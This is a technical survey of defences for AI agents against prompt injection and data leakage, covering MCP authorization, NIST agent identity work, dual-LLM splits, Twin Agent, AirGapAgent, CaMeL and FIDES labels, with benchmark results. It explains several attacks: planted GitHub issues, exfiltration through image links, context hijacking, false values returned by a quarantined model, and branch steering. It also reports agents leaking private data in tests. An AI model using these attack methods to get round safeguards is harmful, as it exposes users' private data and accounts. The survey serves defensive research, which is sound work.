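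NIST favours giving an agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the user or system that operates it. Companies can arrange this for their own agents. It is harder with consumers, because a shop or bank has little control over its customers' agents and may not recognize one that logs in with the customer's password. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

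Giving the agent a separate identity would not have prevented the GitHub leak, because with the same access to private repositories it could still have followed the instructions in the planted issue. But the owner would have had a clearer record of the agent's actions afterward, and an account on which to set tighter limits.

### The current MCP rules

The current revision of MCP's authorization rules, dated 28 July 2026, keeps authorization optional (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). Connectors that support authorization and communicate over the web should follow a draft of OAuth 2.1. Connectors that the AI application starts on the user's computer should instead take their credentials from their local settings, so the OAuth rules do not cover them.

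The strictest rules limit where a token may go. The AI application must name the connector it wants a token for, and the connector must not accept or pass on tokens meant for any other service. These rules prevent a token for one service from working at another. They would not have helped in the GitHub case, where a valid token went to the right connector and the assistant used it for the wrong purpose.

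The Model Context Protocol recommends least privilege but does not require it. A connector should state which scopes a request needs, and the application should ask for no others. If the connector does not state them, the application asks for every scope on the connector's published list. That list is meant to be minimal, but the developer decides how many scopes it includes.

An agent that needs more access later can use a "step-up" procedure, in which the connector refuses the call and lists the missing scopes, and the application requests a new token. This can improve security because a sudden request for private repositories while the agent is reading bug reports could alert the user. However, the new request should also include the earlier scopes so that the agent keeps the permissions it still needs. Access therefore tends to grow during a long task, whereas adaptive least privilege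 would withdraw each permission after use.

In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six refinements in the July revision and finds no fundamentally new ideas among them. Most help an application establish which authorization server it is using, which matters when one agent uses many services. A separate June extension for employers lets a company's login system grant an employee access to every approved connector at once, according to rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026). This spares employees repeated consent screens and lets the company decide which connectors to allow, but it grants access before anyone knows what the day's tasks will require.

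In May, before the revision, the NSA criticized MCP for leaving access control optional and for not requiring tokens to expire. It found that many connectors had no authentication and that others often did not separate permission to read from permission to change or delete. The Frontier Model Forum notes that MCP includes useful controls, such as one-time access to sensitive information, but it agrees with the NSA that their security depends on "implementation discipline" as well as on the protocol. This remains largely true under the July rules. A developer can request access to a single type of data or to everything and comply with the standard either way.

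### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST began a project on these questions in 2026. On 5 February its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper in which Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent can prove its authority to act for someone. They propose building on existing standards, including MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives programs cryptographic identities. Later that month, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS, NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative that includes research on agent identity.

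The project covers only agents inside organizations, though Booth and colleagues may address outside agents from untrusted sources in later work. They also exclude retrieval-augmented generation, which is how Copilot brought a stranger's email into its context. A company could therefore follow the resulting guidance closely and still have the same problem.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in March that people expect finer control over AI agents than existing identity systems provide. Identity systems also fall short within the US government, which as of August had no unified system for identifying its own agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

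NIST has since published advice on several parts of the problem. Its August article recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens and warns against relying on human approval, because users who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

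*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk scheduled for 10 November, describes the practical demonstration project as planned and reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence", its term for AI), offers a summary of the comments and lists a draft project description among the next steps. The NCCoE intends to publish a guide with working examples built from commercial products.

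## Splitting an agent so that the part that reads cannot act

Even with narrower credentials, the same model still reads a stranger's text and decides how to use the owner's access. Privilege separation gives these two jobs to different models. The designs proposed since 2023 differ mainly in how much information they let pass between the two models.

### The dual-LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an assistant made of two language models and ordinary software called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, because Willison assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. The controller runs the tools and passes values between the models. When the quarantined model produces text, the controller stores it under a name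 such as VAR2 and gives the privileged model only the name.

Suppose the user of the email assistant asks for a summary of the morning's messages, one of which contains the stranger's request for the contract. The work then goes as follows:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model calls the inbox tool and specifies that the result should go into VAR1.
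3. The controller fetches the messages and stores them. The privileged model receives only a notice that VAR1 is ready.
4. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1.
5. The controller puts the messages into a prompt for the quarantined model, which reads all of them, including the stranger's.
6. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and reports that it is ready.
7. The privileged model requests that VAR2 go to the user, and the controller displays it.

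The stranger's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, in step 5. If that model follows it, the model can write a misleading summary, but it cannot search the files or send mail. The privileged model can do both, but it never receives any of the message. This protection works even if neither model detects the attack.

Willison lets the controller pass on the quarantined model's output only if ordinary code can verify it, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories. An attacker could then get a message put in the wrong category but could not write a new instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an agent that collects the month's invoices for the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant. An attacker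 might get a hostile file sent to accounting but could not use it to change the destination.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The user still reads the summary, so a hijacked quarantined model could try to persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

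Step 5 carries a further risk because the prompt contains both the stranger's message and the user's private mail. The summary could leak the other messages through an image address, as in EchoLeak. Willison therefore forbids outgoing links and images wherever untrusted content might mix with private data. Giving the quarantined model one message at a time would also help, because the prompt would then contain no other mail to leak.

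### Replaying 649 attacks on OpenClaw

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how much this kind of split helps. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorized messages. Cheng and Tsao ran 22,899 different attack emails against a single OpenClaw agent using GPT-5 mini with no added defence, and 649 (2.8%) succeeded. They then replayed those 649 against three defended versions.

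In the two-agent versions, a reader agent receives the raw email, and its only tool saves a summary. An actor agent can fetch the summary and send mail but never receives the original email. Cheng and Tsao also tested structured messages, in which the summary has fixed fields for the sender, the subject, the body and any action items.

| Version | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
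| Single agent | 649 of 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with structured messages | 92 of 649 | 14.18% |
| Two agents with divided tools | 2 of 649 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with divided tools and structured messages | 0 of 649 | 0% |

Dividing the tools provided most of the protection. With structured messages alone, the model that had read the attack still had the send tool. This defense performed worst against attacks seeking budget figures from the mailbox, 28.3% of which succeeded. Both two-agent versions stopped all attacks of this kind.

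The actor is less isolated than Willison's privileged model, because it reads the summary. In the full pipeline, 63.7% of summaries still carried injected content to the actor. Code checked the summaries for suspicious patterns but recorded them without blocking anything, so the zero in the last row depended on the actor not acting on the injected content. The reader cannot send mail, which is a deterministic control, but the actor's resistance to a hostile summary is probabilistic. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that an attacker could design text to survive summarization, and they did not test such adaptive attacks.

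The choice of attacks also makes the defences look somewhat better than they are. The single agent's attack success rate was 100% because Cheng and Tsao selected attacks that had already succeeded against it, and some of those might have failed on a second try even without a defence. The user's task was to summarize email, which doesn't require sending any, so withholding the send tool from the single agent would also have stopped every attack. Cheng and Tsao did not measure utility, so the experiment doesn't show how well the pipeline would handle a task such as answering a customer, where the actor needs much of what the reader has read.

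### Twin Agent and the hint budget

Some tasks are impossible if nothing crosses the boundary. A programming agent cannot fix a reported bug without information from the report, which a stranger may have written. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) lets a small amount of text through. Its explore agent reads everything, including untrusted content, but cannot take privileged actions. Its safe agent takes those actions and receives only trusted text and a short hint from the explore agent.

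The explore agent also receives the safe agent's history before each step. It can then supply only what the safe agent lacks for its next action, such as which function to examine, instead of summarizing the whole bug report. Hu and colleagues took the idea from data compression, where a program can save space by storing only the difference from what the receiver already has.

They write the goal as a constrained minimization. Let *T* be the trusted text, *U* the untrusted text and *I* the safe agent's history. An undefended agent would choose the action π(*T*, *U*, *I*), and the safe agent, given a hint *H*, chooses π_s(*T*, *H*, *I*). The best hint is the one that minimizes

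D(π_s(*T*, *H*, *I*), π(*T*, *U*, *I*)), subject to length(*H*) ≤ *b*,

where D measures how much the two actions differ and *b* is the hint budget. The system does not compute this minimum. Instead, the explore agent's prompt tells it to pass on only missing, relevant information, and ordinary software cuts off or blocks any hint that exceeds the budget.

Hu and colleagues set the budget at 100 characters for two benchmarks and 200 for AgentDojo. They had observed that attacks on the strongest models usually need a long text to persuade them, while the information needed for one useful step is often short. A detector also screens each hint for injections, and the safe agent's prompt warns that hints are untrusted.

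The three benchmarks involve quite different work. SWE-bench-injected has 232 real bugs in software projects, with instructions to create or delete a file added to the bug reports. The second benchmark is AgentDojo, and the third has 60 customer-management and finance tasks from the DecodingTrust-Agent collection.

| Benchmark and model | Design | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
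| SWE-bench-injected, GPT-5.2 | Single agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents, no communication | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single agent | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Single agent | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Single agent | 96.7% | 26.7% |
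| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

CaMeL is a Google DeepMind design in which the privileged model writes its whole plan before anything reads the untrusted text. Its score here is a little low because Hu and colleagues cut its planning attempts from ten to three to save computation. CaMeL's developers had reported a utility of about 35%. Twin Agent's utility on the AgentDojo Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but its AgentDojo average obscures this drop because utility rose in the other three settings.

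These attacks were static, but Hu and colleagues also used knowledge of the design to build an adaptive one for the bug-fixing agent. It took complete control of the explore agent, which forwarded the attacker's text as its hint every time in a separate test. In full runs, the safe agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of the 232 cases (4.7%). When they ran those 11 cases five more times each, the attack failed every time, so chance seems to have played a large part. However, an attacker can file many bug reports, and Hu and colleagues count any success as a security failure.

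As the hint budget rose from 50 to 200 characters, the agent fixed more bugs, but optimized hostile hints also succeeded more often. The utility figures come from only 20 bugs, so they are better evidence of the trend than of the best setting. At 50 or 100 characters, the system cost about twice as much per task as a single agent.

Hu and colleagues state that Twin Agent "provides no formal guarantees" and that stronger attacks might defeat it. The length limit is deterministic, but whether 100 characters can mislead a model is an empirical question, and the answer may change with the next model or attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had suggested giving a programming agent function names from untrusted documentation, limited to 30 characters each. In a post about their paper, Willison (2025) questioned whether even that was safe, because a name alone might suggest a destructive command.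 The bug-fixing version of Twin Agent also trusts the project's existing files, so a hostile instruction in one of them would reach the safe agent without passing through a hint.

### AirGapAgent and contextual integrity

A split can also keep private data away from the model that deals with outsiders. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) considered an assistant that stores facts about its user and answers questions from others, such as a restaurant taking a booking. The restaurant may need a name and a phone number, but a dishonest one could ask about the user's health or invent an emergency that seems to justify sharing everything. Bagdasarian and colleagues call the second tactic context hijacking.

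The account of what the assistant should share comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting. The theory describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared, such as a promise of confidentiality. A patient's list of medications may properly go to a doctor but not to a restaurant, while a food allergy may go to both.

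According to the theory, almost every private fact is appropriate to share in some setting, so a fixed list of secrets would not work for such an assistant. Context hijacking is hard to resist for the same reason, since the attacker only has to convince the model that it is in a setting where sharing the fact is appropriate.

AirGapAgent prevents the outsider from influencing what data is available. A model called the minimizer receives the user's description of the task and the user's data, and selects the facts the task requires. A second model then talks to the outsider with only those facts in its context, and nothing the outsider writes goes back to the minimizer. Even a completely successful hijacking can therefore extract only the selected facts. When an honest outsider needs more, as a doctor might, the system asks the user.

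Bagdasarian and colleagues tested AirGapAgent on 20 invented people, each with 26 facts, and eight tasks that included booking a table and preparing for a doctor's appointment. The privacy score is the share of inappropriate requests for which the assistant withheld the fact. A single Gemini Ultra model scored 94.4% when the outsider asked plainly and 45.2% under context hijacking. AirGapAgent scored 97.2% and 96.7% in the same two conditions. With GPT-4, it raised the score under hijacking from 31.4% to 86.8%.

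The drawback was that the assistant sometimes lacked facts it should have shared. With Gemini Ultra and plain questions, utility fell from 98.9% to 88.7%. These scores are for multiple-choice answers on an easier subset of the data. On the full set, AirGapAgent's privacy score under hijacking was 93.2%, and it dropped to 84.2% when the model answered in its own words. Gemini Ultra also generated the labels that defined which facts were appropriate to share, which probably favoured the agents that used it.

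The minimizer depends heavily on an accurate description of the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a general area, such as health care, the average privacy score fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The data it reads must also be trustworthy. That was a reasonable assumption for a tidy list of facts, but Copilot's users keep their private data in mailboxes that any stranger can send messages to. A minimizer that read such a mailbox would itself need protection from injection.

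Later tests were much less favourable. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) adapted AirGapAgent to GPT-5 and had it plan trips in long conversations with a hostile travel agent. The attacker obtained the targeted private information in 67.3% of attempts. The researchers attribute this mainly to all-or-nothing filtering. Once the minimizer judges a record relevant, the assistant receives it in full detail, even though it may need only a rough idea of what the user can spend on a trip. The broad task description probably also contributed, given what Bagdasarian and colleagues had found.

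Abdelnabi and colleagues replaced the filter with two "firewalls". One makes personal data less precise before the assistant receives it, so a home address becomes a region and an exact age becomes "adult". The other converts the outsider's messages into a form with fixed fields, such as price per night, and ordinary code checks each value. Hotel names and other free text become neutral labels such as "hotel_1". Together, the firewalls reduced the success rate of privacy attacks to 5.5% on the two user profiles from which the system had learned its rules. Results on two unfamiliar profiles were only slightly worse.

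Both firewalls helped block privacy attacks. In a test with GPT-5 on all four profiles, the attacks succeeded 88.5% of the time with no protection, 29.3% with only the firewall that makes data less precise, 20.7% with only the one that converts messages, and 7.8% with both.

Agents also overshare when nobody is attacking them. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 936 office and personal tasks that they could complete without disclosing protected information. In one task, an agent writing an update on a job candidate for the hiring manager included a sensitive background-check record. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to make oversharing tempting, so leaks are probably less common in everyday use.

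The agents protected obvious secrets better than facts whose sensitivity depends on the setting. On average, they leaked credit-card details 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time. Contextual integrity requires judging sensitivity by setting, and a minimizer built on the same models may well share the agents' weakness. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, a 2026 overview, reports a criticism that AI research applies contextual integrity only in part, for example by neglecting how norms change, but argues that even partial use can make agents more trustworthy.

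### When the reader returns a false value

Separating the models protects the plan but not the values that go into it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits Google DeepMind researchers with finding this flaw in the dual-LLM pattern. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different address. The controller then carries out the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

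CaMeL handles this by having the privileged model write its plan as a small program. The software that runs the program tracks which values came from untrusted sources, and can block an email to an unfamiliar address or ask the user first. FIDES similarly combines labels on data with a quarantined model. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and that users may tire of approval requests.

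A false answer can also leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses agents mathematically, with computer-checked proofs. In this model, an injection into a dual-LLM agent can only corrupt an answer, but the corrupted answer may depend on everything in the query. If the controller gives the quarantined model the user's private notes along with a stranger's email and uses the answer as a reply, the reply can contain the notes. Each query should therefore include only the private data it needs. AirGapAgent uses a minimizer for this.

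Fixed formats do not solve the problem either, because a false value can have the right format. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that a dishonest travel agent can enter an invented price in a valid field. Their firewall may even make this fraud harder to notice, since it removes pushy language that might have raised suspicion. About three-quarters of the remaining security failures in their tests involved manipulating the user's choices, mostly toward valid insurance products or extras the user did not need.

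### When the plan depends on the content

The strictest designs require the privileged model to plan before anything reads the untrusted text. This suits a request to send today's schedule to a named person, because the steps and the recipient are known at the start. It does not suit a request like "do what Maria asks in her last message", or a bug whose cause emerges only after several failed repairs. In Hu and colleagues' bug-fixing test, the isolated pair was perfectly secure but did not fix any bugs.

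Withdrawing tools from a single agent has a similar drawback. An agent that loses its send tool when it opens an email cannot answer that email. Dongol proved, under stated assumptions about how a model obeys injections, that an agent with a fixed plan leaks nothing extra if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, software permanently removes every tool an injection could use. Removing the tools later leaves a gap in which the injection can act.

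Agents that operate a computer through its screen are particularly hard to split this way, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write one plan in advance, with branches for everything it predicted might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined model then looked at the screen to determine which condition held. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

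An attacker cannot add a step to such a plan, but a deceptive page can still make the quarantined model report a false condition, so the software follows the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their demonstrations, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the agent to a malicious site. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm. Both checks are probabilistic, and they found attacks that weaken each. In Chrome's browsing agent, the isolated model instead reviews proposed actions without seeing the web pages.

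*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which each branch of the plan has its own list of permitted sites and tools. When the agent could check a condition only by reading untrusted content, the planner asks the user about it before finalizing the plan. This partly solves the problem, if the user knows the answer before the agent reads that content.

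Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents that rely on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that making the two-model split a permanent part of an agent's architecture is too rigid. It treats the split as one way to keep conversations separate, so that a program could open an isolated conversation when a task needs one.

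## FIDES: labels that follow data and decide which actions are allowed

Splitting an agent keeps hostile text away from its plan, but a value that passes through the plan can still be false or private. Information-flow control tracks such values with software that labels each piece of data, updates the labels as the agent combines data, and checks them before each action. Computer scientists have studied the technique since the 1970s. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues applied it to AI agents in a design called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

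### Labels and the join rule

Each label has two parts. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality part can be simply public or secret, or it can list the people who may read the data.

When an agent derives something from two pieces of data, the result gets the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. For lists of readers, the join is the intersection. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

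Labels form a lattice if they are ordered by restrictiveness and any two have a join. Data may flow toward more restrictive labels but not back. The simplest labels mark data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret, which gives four combinations. Trusted public data is at the bottom of the lattice and can go anywhere, and untrusted secret data is at the top.

Nobody can reliably tell which words in a model's context influenced which words of its output. FIDES therefore assumes that everything in the context influenced everything the model produced. In its simplest form, the system works as follows:

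1. The conversation begins with the developer's instructions and the user's request, which normally count as trusted and public.
2. A tool returns a labelled result, and the software joins that label to the label of the context.
3. The model proposes another tool call. The call and its arguments inherit the context's label.
4. Ordinary software compares these labels with the policy for the tool. It runs the call if the policy allows it, and otherwise blocks it or asks the user.
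5. The new result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

The check in step 4 is deterministic. An injection may completely mislead the model in step 3, but it cannot change the label on the text that contained it.

### What the labels allow

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The other permits data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. This second policy limits what an attacker can learn, but by itself it does not prevent injections, because a misled agent could still send something harmful to a permitted reader.

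For tools that send data, a developer can require both conditions or accept either one. Accepting either lets users share a document with someone new, as long as the agent has not read anything untrusted. Once the agent has, it can send data only to people already allowed to read that data. Researchers call this robust declassification, meaning that an attacker cannot trigger the release of a secret.

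Microsoft gives an example in which nobody attacks the agent. Alex asks it to deal with unanswered mail. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but may not see them yet. After the agent has read both emails, anything it writes may draw on both, so the permitted readers are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco is not in this set, so the agent cannot send him the reply automatically. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the set would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send the reply. The rule is cautious because the label records what the agent read, not what it wrote. Even a reply telling Marco only that the figures aren't ready would be blocked.

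The same method blocks the attack on GitHub's connector. The planted issue is labeled untrusted and the private repository's contents are labeled private, so the context becomes (untrusted, private) once the agent has read both. A policy then forbids the agent from posting anywhere public. Work that involves only public repositories, or only private ones, can continue. This policy is more flexible than Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session, since an agent could still use a public bug report to fix private code.

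### Hiding results from the planner

A basic agent with labels soon becomes almost useless, because once it reads a single untrusted email, its context becomes untrusted and every consequential action that follows is blocked. FIDES avoids this by storing tool results in variables, as in the dual-LLM pattern, so that the planner (the model that chooses the tool calls) receives only the variables' names.

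FIDES hides a piece of data only if adding it to the context would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner might therefore see when an email arrived while its subject and body remain hidden. This gives the planner more information than it would have if FIDES hid every result.

When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, the software inserts the stored value along with that value's label. A trusted call can then have an untrusted argument, which allows more precise policies. For example, a policy for a messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but allow message text from the web.

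The planner can also query a quarantined model about a variable, and the answer goes into a new variable. If the planner needs to read the contents, it can inspect the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

The planner can reduce this drawback by limiting the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. The software that generates the output prevents any other answer. FIDES adds the type of answer to the label and ranks the types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a list to free text. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A policy can therefore accept these two types of answer from untrusted text and still refuse free text.

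### Tasks that depend on the data

Whether variables are enough depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and final response would solve it whatever the data is. If S(*d*) is the set of sequences that solve the task for data *d*, the task is data-independent when the intersection of S(*d*) over all possible *d* is not empty. In a data-dependent task, the agent must learn something from the data before it can choose its next step.

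| User's request | Type of task | How FIDES handles it | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send my top three emails to a colleague on Slack | Data-independent | Passes the hidden emails straight to the messaging tool | Reach the colleague |
| Summarize the three emails and send the summary | Data-independent | The quarantined model writes the summary into a new variable | Falsify or empty the summary |
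| If one of the emails asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar | Data-dependent | The planner sees a yes-or-no answer, and the quarantined model then extracts the details | Create an unwanted event or change its details |

The calendar request needs a relaxed policy because even a yes or no from a stranger's email is untrusted data. Some requests do not fit this method at all. For example, carrying out the tasks on a to-do list may require the planner to read free text that someone else wrote.

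### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with one of the benchmark's fixed attacks. AgentDojo does not include labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore matched the attacks perfectly, which would be hard to achieve in a real mailbox.

They also reviewed the successful attacks by hand and excluded some that the benchmark had misjudged, such as calls that the policy had in fact blocked. By this count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic GPT-4o agent. Twenty succeeded against the tool filter from the original AgentDojo study, and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES. None succeeded against the basic agent with the same checks either, so the benefit of the variables was in utility:

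| AgentDojo setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same checks. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the advantage grew to 16 points. Travel tasks were the exception with GPT-4o, because the policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often misused the variables. Switching to o1 raised FIDES's utility on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

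FIDES compares less favourably with an unprotected agent. With GPT-4o, the basic agent without checks averaged about 84%, while FIDES with checks averaged 50%. Costa and colleagues highlight a drop of only 6.3 points from using variables with the checks off, but that figure is for o1. With GPT-4o, the drop was 23.7 points.

The policies were meant to block many of the lost tasks. About 44% of the banking tasks are data-dependent, and several require the agent to follow instructions in a file. Other tasks succeeded by luck. In one, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged the transaction by its large amount and never read the hidden description, so the context stayed trusted and the policy allowed the change.

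The tests did not include constrained answers, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The tests therefore provide no evidence on how safe it is to accept a yes or no from untrusted text.

### Planning for fewer approvals

An agent with labels may be just as useful in practice despite a lower score. Many products ask the user to approve consequential actions, and benchmark scores usually leave out that work. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the approvals an agent needed for the tasks it completed, and the share of tasks it completed without any.

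The PRUDENTIA agent adds three things to FIDES. It gives the planner each tool's policy and the current label of the planner's context, so the planner can avoid steps that would require approval. Before revealing a variable, the planner must explain why and list the tool calls it expects to make afterward. It can also ask the user to endorse data, which changes the data's label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

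With OpenAI's o3-mini, the four agents in the AgentDojo comparison performed as follows:

| Agent | Approvals needed for completed tasks | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, although PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while attacks on the basic agent succeeded between 14.6% and 61.1% of the time. But the only user tasks in WASP were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent could do both without reading what strangers had written.

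These results assume that users approve legitimate actions and refuse malicious ones. Endorsement makes this assumption more important, because one careless click marks every instruction in an email as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues did not add an equivalent for secrets, since whether private data may go to someone depends heavily on the situation. For secrets, the user still approves individual calls.

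### Information carried by choices

An agent can reveal a secret without copying any of it, which researchers call an implicit flow. Suppose an assistant reads a medical test result and books an appointment with a specialist only if the result is positive. Anyone who sees the booking can guess the result, even if the booking doesn't mention the test.

FIDES does not prevent such leaks because it guarantees only explicit secrecy, which covers data that moves directly into an output but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because closing it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. The guarantee also excludes clues from timing and message length.

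Even software that tracks choices can miss some of this information. A common method raises a value's label when a program changes the value because of a secret. If the program doesn't change the value, the label stays the same, even though the unchanged value can also reveal the secret. Security researchers described this problem in the 1970s.

Noninterference is the property that rules out both kinds of leak. If a program runs twice with inputs that differ only in their secrets, an observer who may see only public data gets the same results both times. The property also applies to integrity, where changing only the untrusted inputs must not change the trusted outputs.

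### The LLMbda calculus

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of noninterference for the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Programs in this language can prompt a model, open a separate conversation, clear a conversation and run code that the model writes. Every value and conversation has a label. If a choice depends on a secret, the language stops the program from adding to a public conversation as a result, which prevents leaks through values left unchanged.

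A model's answers are partly random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) be the probabilities that the observer sees outcome *q* in two runs that differ only in their secrets. A run may also fail to finish, with probabilities *d*_μ and *d*_ν. The theorem implies that

½ Σ |μ(*q*) − ν(*q*)| ≤ (*d*_μ + *d*_ν) / 2.

If both runs always finish, the right side is zero and the observer's probabilities are identical. Otherwise, secrets may influence whether a run finishes. A run that a policy blocks counts as unfinished, so the block can reveal a little about the secrets. Most guarantees of this kind allow the same exception.

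Garby and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. The proofs cover every program in the calculus, including agents that write and run their own code. They also cover the interpreter that runs these programs and calls the model. Garby and colleagues believe this interpreter is the first agent harness with machine-checked security theorems about its executable code. They also prove that endorsing untrusted data cannot weaken the protection of secrets.

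The theorems assume that developers have labelled the data sources correctly and placed checks on every sensitive tool. They also treat all data sources as part of the program, but a real agent uses outside services that can change independently.

### All but two of 1,296 attacks

To see whether such a strict language was practical, Garby and colleagues used it to build an agent called Randori. In most agents, an error message from a failed attempt can carry untrusted data into the next attempt. Randori avoids this by testing its plan on artificial data before using the real account. Its plan may also endorse certain untrusted data, but the model decides to do so before reading any of that data.

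Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which give 144 combinations of a user task and an attack. They ran each combination three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 runs, and Randori resisted all but two attacks. In 97 of the combinations, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so separating the planner from untrusted text was generally enough to defeat it. The other 47 combinations test the labels better, and they account for 423 of the runs and both failures.

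Both failures occurred on the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan endorsed them because the user had told the agent to follow the file. Without endorsement, Randori blocked this attack too, but its utility fell from 75% to 62.5% with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

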